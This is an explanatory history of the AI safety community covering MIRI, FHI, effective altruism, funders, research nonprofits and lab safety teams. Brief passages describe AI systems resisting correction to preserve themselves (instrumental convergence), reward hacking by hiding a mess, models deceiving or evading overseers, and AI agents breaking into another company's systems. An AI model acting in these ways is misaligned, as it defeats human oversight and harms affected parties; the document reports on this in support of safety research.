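# The AI safety community: its history, institutions, funders and public image

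## Where the community came from, 2000–2016

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, organisations, donors and student groups that works to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe or human extinction. It has no formal membership, but in practice people belong to it if they work on that problem or pay others to. It does not include most people who make AI safer in an everyday sense, such as an engineer who tests a driverless car's braking software or a scholar who measures racial bias in a hiring tool. The community took shape between 2000 and 2016 around a few internet forums, a small American charity and an institute at Oxford.

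An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Many early members of the AI safety community came from two neighbouring movements, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). Rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, try to reason better and often worry about AI. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers do the most good. Many also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

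### From building a superintelligence to warning about one

In July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the community's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It set out to build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and later warned about such machines. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, had drafted plans for one in the late 1990s, when he was around twenty, and posted them to mailing lists of transhumanists, people who want technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

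The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's tax filings, listed by year in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, show how its purpose changed. Until 2006 the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it added the words "safe" and "stable" and the aim of fostering a research community. From 2010 it also hoped to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". By 2013 its stated purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and building such an intelligence was listed last, to be done only "as necessary".

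Between 2000 and 2003, before the institute's paperwork reflected the change, Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who knew him from a transhumanist list, described the best-known example of this worry in 2003: a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the earth into paperclip factories. It does this not out of malice but because its designers gave it a goal that left out everything else people care about. Even so, the institute kept backing attempts to build general AI for years. It announced a programming language for the purpose in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003, and in 2008 it helped start OpenCog, an open-source AI project led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's research director. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after his colleagues had lost interest in OpenCog.

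Each early forum reached a different audience. Yudkowsky tried out drafts on a few dedicated readers of SL4, a mailing list that opened in February 2000. In 2003 he said there that his institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and Bostrom's Oxford institute started in November 2006, reached people who cared about good judgement but had never thought about superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays there, now called the Sequences, that was more or less the book he had promised. In February 2009 he used the essays to seed LessWrong, where readers could post as well as comment. Yudkowsky's institute soon described LessWrong as a key place to recruit, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there.

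Very little money was involved. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important donor until 2015. Five years after Thiel's match, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000. The small size of these donations helps explain why the theft of $118,803 in 2009 did the institute so much damage. Several of the larger donors first came across the institute through Yudkowsky's serialized Harry Potter fan fiction, in which Harry reasons like a scientist.

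Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011, was running it by November, and made it more like a research organisation. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that April Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics.

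### Forums in place of journals

Few of the people writing about these questions in the 2000s had academic posts, and no journal covered the subject, so they argued on their own websites. Posts went up the same day, public comments took the place of peer review, and links served as citations. Late in 2008, for instance, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. MIRI published the exchange as a book five years later. From 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a yearly post on LessWrong reviewed new alignment research and compared the charities that produced it.

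LessWrong had declined by the mid-2010s, when many of its best writers had moved to their own blogs. Oliver Habryka and a small team rebuilt it, opening a test version in 2017 and replacing the old site in 2018. Anyone can register, though moderators check newcomers' first contributions. Readers vote posts up or down, and the front page favours recent, high-scoring posts. Votes count for more when they come from users with more "karma", the total of votes on a user's own writing. Unlike most journals, the site also has users return to older posts once a year and vote on which ones have held up.

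The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 for technical work. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum, which uses the same software and much the same voting system. Registration is open, and the forum covers a wider range of subjects, including malaria and animal welfare.

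Weighted voting gives the most power to people whose views existing readers already liked. Hard criticism still appeared on LessWrong, including the best-known attack on the Singularity Institute, described below. The bigger problem was that a computer science professor had no reason to read a blog post by someone without a degree, however many votes it had. Someone had to turn the forum's arguments into papers that academics would cite, and researchers at Oxford did much of that work.

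### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005–2024

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, had just given the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the institute's first three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, wrote the institute's history when it closed. In that history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), he describes the early years as productive and rather scattered. Between November 2005 and July 2007 a handful of people produced 40 journal papers and five books, some of it only to satisfy grant terms. Much of the work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Until 2016 a fifth of the institute's income came from a reinsurance company that wanted help with its catastrophe models.

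AI became the main focus almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its staff also wrote academic versions of two claims that had been circulating on the forums. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee kindness. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. Together they turn the paperclip story into an argument that intelligence alone does not give a system good goals, and that a system with bad goals has reason to resist correction.

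In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance, which grew into the largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Open Philanthropy, later the community's largest funder, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers, in 2020.

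FHI's alumni later made up much of the field. Jan Leike helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Katja Grace started AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the first executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

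They left because of the faculty's restrictions. In 2020 the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The people involved disagree about why the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg writes that bureaucracy suffocated it, and reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But he also concedes that he and his colleagues neglected university politics and kept an informal structure long after they had outgrown it. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, found former staff who were more critical. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI had constantly and seriously harmed itself by being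 uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter describing Bostrom as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford has said only that it regularly reviews its research structures and decided to close this one. Bostrom says officials told him they lacked the capacity to manage it.

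In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had heard that a critic was about to release it. In it he asserted that black people are less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. The university also told Bostrom that the affair had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The dates partly support this, since the freeze began more than two years before the email came out. In the EA Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone whom reviewers had consulted about FHI's place in Oxford called the relationship "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy. The scandal probably weakened support for FHI further, but it looks more like a late contributing factor than the cause. The faculty still housed the Global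 Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with overlapping interests, when FHI shut, so it was not opposed to the subject itself.

### How effective altruists came to AI

Toby Ord, who later wrote *The Precipice*, came to FHI as a philosopher preoccupied with poverty. He had calculated that a charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that by living modestly on a professor's salary he could pay for some 42,000 cures in his lifetime. In 2009 he met William MacAskill, a graduate student, for a coffee that lasted five hours, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). That November they and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" came two years later, from a vote among 17 people on what to call an umbrella charity.

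A habit of comparing ways to do good led people from this work, which had nothing to do with AI, to AI safety. Ord argued that health programmes in poor countries differ so much in what they achieve per pound that a donor who fails to compare them can easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. The same may be true of whole causes, and effective altruists came to compare them by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few others are working on the cause) and tractability (how much extra effort would accomplish).

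AI did extremely well on scale if one counted future people. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom took 10<sup>16</sup> as a conservative estimate of the future lives the earth could support. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10<sup>-8</sup>, saves 10<sup>8</sup> (a hundred million) lives in expectation, far more than any malaria programme. AI also did well on neglectedness, because a field with a few dozen researchers gains more from one recruit than global health does. It was weakest on tractability, because nobody could show that a paper on decision theory had made extinction less likely, whereas a trial can show that bed nets save children. Supporters answered that early work could at least found a field, and that with stakes so large even a slim chance of success was worth pursuing. But it is risky to argue by multiplying a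 tiny probability by an enormous number, and Bostrom had described how this can go wrong in a 2009 paper, "Pascal's Mugging".

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a thorough critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend it. He argued, among other things, that its staff had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool. A map program is a tool because it finds the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. Karnofsky argued that if developers built powerful AI to advise people rather than act on its own, a runaway machine might never arise, and research on giving such a machine the right goals might be irrelevant.

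Yudkowsky replied the following month. He argued that a driver can check a route by looking at it, but nobody can check a plan whose consequences only the machine can foresee. Whoever follows the plan has to trust that the machine ranked its options by the right standard, so the problem of giving it the right goals remains. The reply shows that advice from a superhuman system would not be safe merely because it was advice. It is a weaker objection to the idea that developers could get most of what they want from narrower systems, which Eric Drexler developed at length at FHI in 2019. Karnofsky came to see the cause as important, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, made AI a focus area in 2016.

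Personal ties shaped the community as much as arguments did. In 2013 staff from MIRI, GiveWell and Giving What We Can spent a week together at the first EA Summit, near San Francisco. The speakers included Thiel, Tallinn and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay on famine had inspired Ord. The same year Nick Beckstead finished a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future, and it won many effective altruists over to longtermism.

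Opinion in the movement changed more slowly than later accounts tend to suggest. In a 2014 survey of the movement, summarised in the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, while 54% supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". Respondents could choose several causes, so the second figure does not show how many favoured AI in particular. The share who put such causes first then grew only slightly each year, and in 2019 about 22% said they had switched to them since joining. From about 2015 the movement's leaders began to recommend direct work over earning money to give away, because a few billionaires had made funds plentiful and skilled people were scarce. This suited AI safety, which needed trained researchers more than small donations.

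### What changed between 2014 and 2016

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had begun as a chapter, came out in 2014. He argued that a machine much more capable than people could end up deciding humanity's future, and that its makers might get only one chance to give it the right goals. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who would help found OpenAI the next year, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Praise from these entrepreneurs brought attention and money, but it is weak evidence of what researchers thought.

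The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. Four of the five had attended workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, an offshoot of the Singularity Institute. FLI appealed directly to AI researchers. In January 2015 it brought leading AI scientists to Puerto Rico to meet people from FHI and MIRI, and then published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed it, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The letter was mild and did not mention extinction, so a signature shows little more than that a researcher thought safety a respectable topic.

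Days later Musk gave FLI $10 million. That July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with Open Philanthropy contributing some of the money. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million. Grants also went to established computer scientists known for other work, such as Thomas Dietterich and Percy Liang, which meant that machine-learning professors could pay students to work on safety for the first time.

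In June 2016, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One of them, Dario Amodei, had sat in on a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about the Singularity Institute. They mostly left superintelligence aside and asked how an ordinary learning system might cause an accident. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter (a side effect), or cover up a mess because its reward depends on seeing none (reward hacking). It might also need more human feedback than anyone has time to give, try something dangerous while learning, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they do harm. Researchers could set up each of these problems in a small simulation and measure progress.

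That paper seems the most likely to have persuaded people in machine learning, though the evidence is circumstantial. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners had doubted there was any science in AI safety, and that FHI's researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences. For example, a 2016 paper by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind showed how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. "Concrete Problems" addressed the same doubt on a larger scale, and later researchers have cited it thousands of times. *Superintelligence* seems less likely to have changed minds in the field. Russell, the community's most prominent ally among AI professors, was interested in its ideas before Bostrom's book came out. The 2009 edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky, and he gave the keynote at an FHI conference in 2013.

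The best evidence of what machine-learning researchers thought is a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of authors at two leading conferences in the field. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Nobody had asked the same group these questions before 2014, so it is unclear from the survey whether the book, the letter, the grants or the paper had changed their views.

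## Funders, research groups and training programmes, 2015–2026

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began funding AI safety in 2015. Few people worked on the problem then, so the early grants mostly paid for training and for new research centres, which were free to try different approaches. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that this "felt highly speculative at the time".

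### The first large donors

In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant looks worse in hindsight. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organisation became more of a business.

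In the same year, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI, the community's oldest organisation, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much. It had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it had strong doubts about MIRI's research. It increased its support after an outside machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

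Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had supported MIRI since its early years, has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. SFF has few permanent staff. For each round it recruits several "recommenders", often people who have been in the community for years, and uses a procedure called the S-process to combine their judgements. Each recommender estimates how much good each applicant would do with an extra dollar, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. A program then simulates giving each recommender a budget and spends it in small steps, each time on the applicant where that recommender sees the most value, given what the others have already contributed. Tallinn and any other donors set each recommender's weight and can adjust the result.

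The S-process differs from averaging the recommenders' scores. Suppose two recommenders have $100,000 each to allocate, and a student course and a research lab could each use $200,000. The first recommender scores the course at 9 points per dollar and the lab at 6, while the second scores the course at 0 and the lab at 6. The lab's average score is 6 and the course's is 4.5, so averaging would give the lab all the money. Under the S-process, the first recommender's $100,000 goes to the course and the second's goes to the lab. One enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, which helps unusual ideas but also funds some that most recommenders think are useless.

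SFF made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who had rebuilt LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons, which uses SFF's procedure but is meant to run four rounds a year with less work for applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, supports individuals, independent researchers and new projects that are too small for most foundations, typically with grants of $5,000 to $200,000. Its payouts have fallen in recent years, and by 2026 it was warning applicants of delays.

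### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly looked likely to overtake all of these donors. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, with William MacAskill as an adviser. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed $132 million to 262 grants and investments, and by September the total had passed $160 million. Some of the money went to computer science professors to let them skip a semester of teaching and do research. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who has studied the community, said in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that such professors often treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it.

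FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. It is unclear how much of the $160 million the fund had paid out. Students, independent researchers and new nonprofits that were waiting for an instalment lost it. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement funding and also raised its standards for new grants.

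Grantees who had already been paid could also lose the money, because a bankruptcy estate can reclaim ("claw back") some payments that a company made before it failed. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center voluntarily returned $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, the AI company that Dario and Daniela Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff. The estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

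### Where the money comes from in 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger says more capable models had made safety experiments easier to do, so the main limit became money and people rather than ideas. The table gives figures from a 2026 digest of eleven funders for all AI safety work. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

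| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | about 20 | about 20 |
| Total | about 555 | about 1,790 |

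On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Both shares are rough, partly because many of the entries are guesses from public information. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is twice what it appeared to have moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, as when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which then makes its own grants. Coefficient's figure for 2025 leaves out any grants it did not publish. Berger warned in March that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, though by May its staff expected to spend about $1 billion.

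Coefficient has had trouble spending money as fast as it would like. A new grantmaker there could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when Coefficient fails to fill such a job, the spending is usually delayed. Critics in the community question this because SFF's temporary recommenders direct millions after a month or two of part-time work. Coefficient's staff reply that SFF mostly chooses among applications, whereas they increasingly look for gaps, outline an organisation that could fill one and then recruit somebody to found it. That approach takes more time per dollar and gives Coefficient, the largest funder, more say over what the field works on. Berger says he wants to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

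### Why AI share prices matter

Much of this money now comes from the industry that the community wants to make safer. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. Four of the funders in the table therefore either invested early in Anthropic or are backed by someone who did. When the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, The New York Times, quoted by Jacobine, expected Moskovitz's stake to be worth billions. Moskovitz and Tuna have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so a rise in Anthropic's share price is likely to mean larger grants.

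Anthropic's founders and staff may become even larger donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's stock market listing valued it at a record $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund. It will match employees' stock donations at up to three to one, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

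How much of this money will arrive is very uncertain. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same pledge about 30% lower in October, using the last private share price. A 10% fall from the listing price would remove $11 billion, about eleven times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable, a point Canelakes (2026) repeated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* after the listing. The money also does not have to go to AI safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for a share.

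The tie also creates a conflict of interest. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate. Outside scrutiny of AI companies thus depends partly on how much those companies are worth. Some members of the community also suspect that Coefficient's financial and personal links to Anthropic lead it to avoid groups that want to halt AI development. This is hard to test because outsiders rarely see which proposals a funder rejected or why. Moskovitz has, however, said publicly that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are moving too fast for society to control.

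### What the nonprofits do

Most of the independent groups specialise. Redwood Research does technical research, especially on "control", which means safely getting useful work out of a model even if it is trying to evade its overseers. FAR.AI also does technical research and runs events for other researchers. METR and Apollo Research evaluate models. METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and Apollo tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Both depend on access to AI companies' models for much of this work.

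Policy groups write for officials. They include the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as Allan Dafoe's team at Oxford, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Advocacy groups address the public and politicians more directly. PauseAI organises protests for a halt to the development of more powerful systems, and ControlAI lobbies legislators. The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would put communication and policy ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

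The Future of Life Institute ran the Puerto Rico conference in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it digital coins then worth about $665 million. Because of this gift, it can campaign for restrictions on AI without Coefficient's approval and regardless of Anthropic's share price.

### The route into the field

Field-building is the community's name for work that enlarges the field, such as courses, fellowships and career advice. Many recruits start in a student group like the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, where they read and discuss a set list of papers for several weeks. BlueDot Impact offers similar courses online to accepted applicants. AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, puts volunteers into small teams that work part-time on a research project for a few months.

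MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the best-known of the more advanced programmes. It pairs fellows with established researchers, who supervise their projects. It started as a side project of students linked to Stanford, received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, and had five fellows in its first cohort. Coefficient Giving reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and admits 4–7% of applicants.

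MATS says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course put the share at 37%, up from 5% before the course. Each organisation measured its own alumni, and the figures are not directly comparable because MATS takes people who are already close to a research job. Neither figure accounts for alumni who would have entered the field anyway. MATS admits 4–7% of applicants, so it could probably report good placement even if it taught its fellows very little.

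The programmes produce far more beginners than experienced people. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year. Employers were short of senior researchers to supervise them, and hired mainly juniors who needed little supervision. They also struggled to find heads of operations and other managers, because nearly all the fellowships select for research skill.

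### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese has twice estimated the size of the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. In 2022 he estimated about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. In 2025 he estimated about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. For each organisation he could find, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess at the headcount.

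McAleese's totals rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year, but the curves he fitted to his 2025 data give only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. The totals overstate growth because the 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but that he had missed. The fitted curves understate it because they assign each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years and hides any growth inside an organisation. DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. The true rate probably lies somewhere between the two estimates.

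McAleese's totals are probably too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety under another name. He added that the figure for his own centre was far too small. McAleese largely agreed. Other errors inflated the totals, including one organisation that McAleese had entered twice, but they were smaller.

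If the field has kept growing at a pace between his two growth rates, the same method would give roughly 1,400 to 1,550 FTEs for 2026. More people than that are finishing fellowships this year, even allowing for those who complete more than one. Unless hiring has sped up a lot, many of them will not find a job in the field.

### Is the community insular?

People who read the same forums train the recruits, judge the grant applications and do much of the hiring, so the community is an obvious subject for sociologists. The best-known academic account is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when FTX's money seemed likely to give a small, tight-knit group much more influence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method as ethnography, in which the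 researchers observed how members behave on forums, on forecasting platforms and in prize contests.

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argues that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities. Forums and career advisers bring people in and tell them which jobs matter. Forecasters turn a general worry about AI into dates and probabilities that others can quote, and researchers turn it into technical problems. Prize competitions pay newcomers to work on the community's questions. The Future Fund, for example, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI.

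Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that these activities reinforce one another. A student can find a reading group, a career adviser, a research question and a grant without leaving the network. They are less convincing when they call the network "one coherent" community, or when they write that having members in companies, universities and policy groups "ensures" its continued influence. Describing where people work does not show that they changed anyone's mind. The researchers also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so it is hard to know whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields, which also have summer schools and prizes. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday whose contributors reviewed one another's work, partly because earlier reviewers elsewhere had found several of the papers too negative or too sweeping.

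Members of the community have conceded much of the criticism. In *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an organiser worries that some participants come to believe AI risk is important without understanding why or having met strong counterarguments. *aog's Shortform* defends separate venues on practical grounds: people who disagree about basic assumptions spend all their time debating those instead of the question at hand. Specialists like to talk to each other for this reason, but the same habit could let a shared mistake survive for years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. One reader who replied to Transformer agreed, and added that people who speak mainly to each other have not found language that outsiders can follow. Campos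 and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the common charge of "near-monoculture" partly to rationalist habits, such as a preference for settling moral questions by calculation.

Other evidence suggests a looser and more divided group. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement among them than an outsider might expect. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study, mapped who writes papers with whom and found that researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. Safety research has also moved well beyond the forums. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025, 97.1% of them from machine-learning and language-processing venues.

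That last figure is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because a count of peer-reviewed papers excludes forum posts. Catastrophic risks are also almost absent from the papers in *Whose Safety?*, so either the community leaves out its main concern when it writes for conferences, or many of the authors do not belong to it. Only 63 of the papers appeared at the three AI ethics venues in the sample, so safety researchers may have joined mainstream computer science but still have little contact with the people who study AI's present harms.

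Concentrated funding is probably a bigger threat to independent thinking than the forums are. Anyone can post a dissenting view on LessWrong for free, but working on it full-time requires a salary, and nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025 came from one funder.

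## Safety advocates inside AI companies and governments, 2016–2026

Many people who fear advanced AI work for the companies that build it. They are betting that somebody will build it regardless, and that it is better if cautious people are involved. A safety-minded company whose models match its rivals' can test safeguards on the most capable systems, show competitors that safeguards are affordable and tell governments what it has seen. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, adds that such a company can try out rules that regulators might later impose on everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this strategy a "race to the top". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei says the strategy works far better when the company is at the frontier.

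The usual objection is that a company can only stay at the frontier by speeding up the race. It has to raise billions, release products and hire talented engineers, and its rivals respond to each advance. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, complains in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic has persuaded people that superintelligence can be safe in the right hands, which nobody knows to be true.

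Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is the fullest defence by someone who took such a job. He moved in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He also argues that one person's job at a company can do good even if the company as a whole does harm. This second claim is easier to defend, because a company rarely slows down when one safety researcher turns it down. But it does not answer the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too many of the field's best people, and Carlsmith more or less accepts that he is making this worse. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs its approval only for what he writes about his work there, but he admits that colleagues, salary and shares could still change his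 views.

### The first safety teams and the founding of Anthropic

DeepMind's founders had ties to the community from the start. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit in 2010. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who sat on it. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. By 2017 both companies had small technical safety teams.

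That year the two teams published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" together. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Amodei were among its authors. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one in each pair. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, which had continued any text they were given, and it helped create ChatGPT, which follows instructions. So the safety teams' most successful early idea made models more obedient and also much easier to sell, and both supporters and critics of the bet can cite it as evidence.

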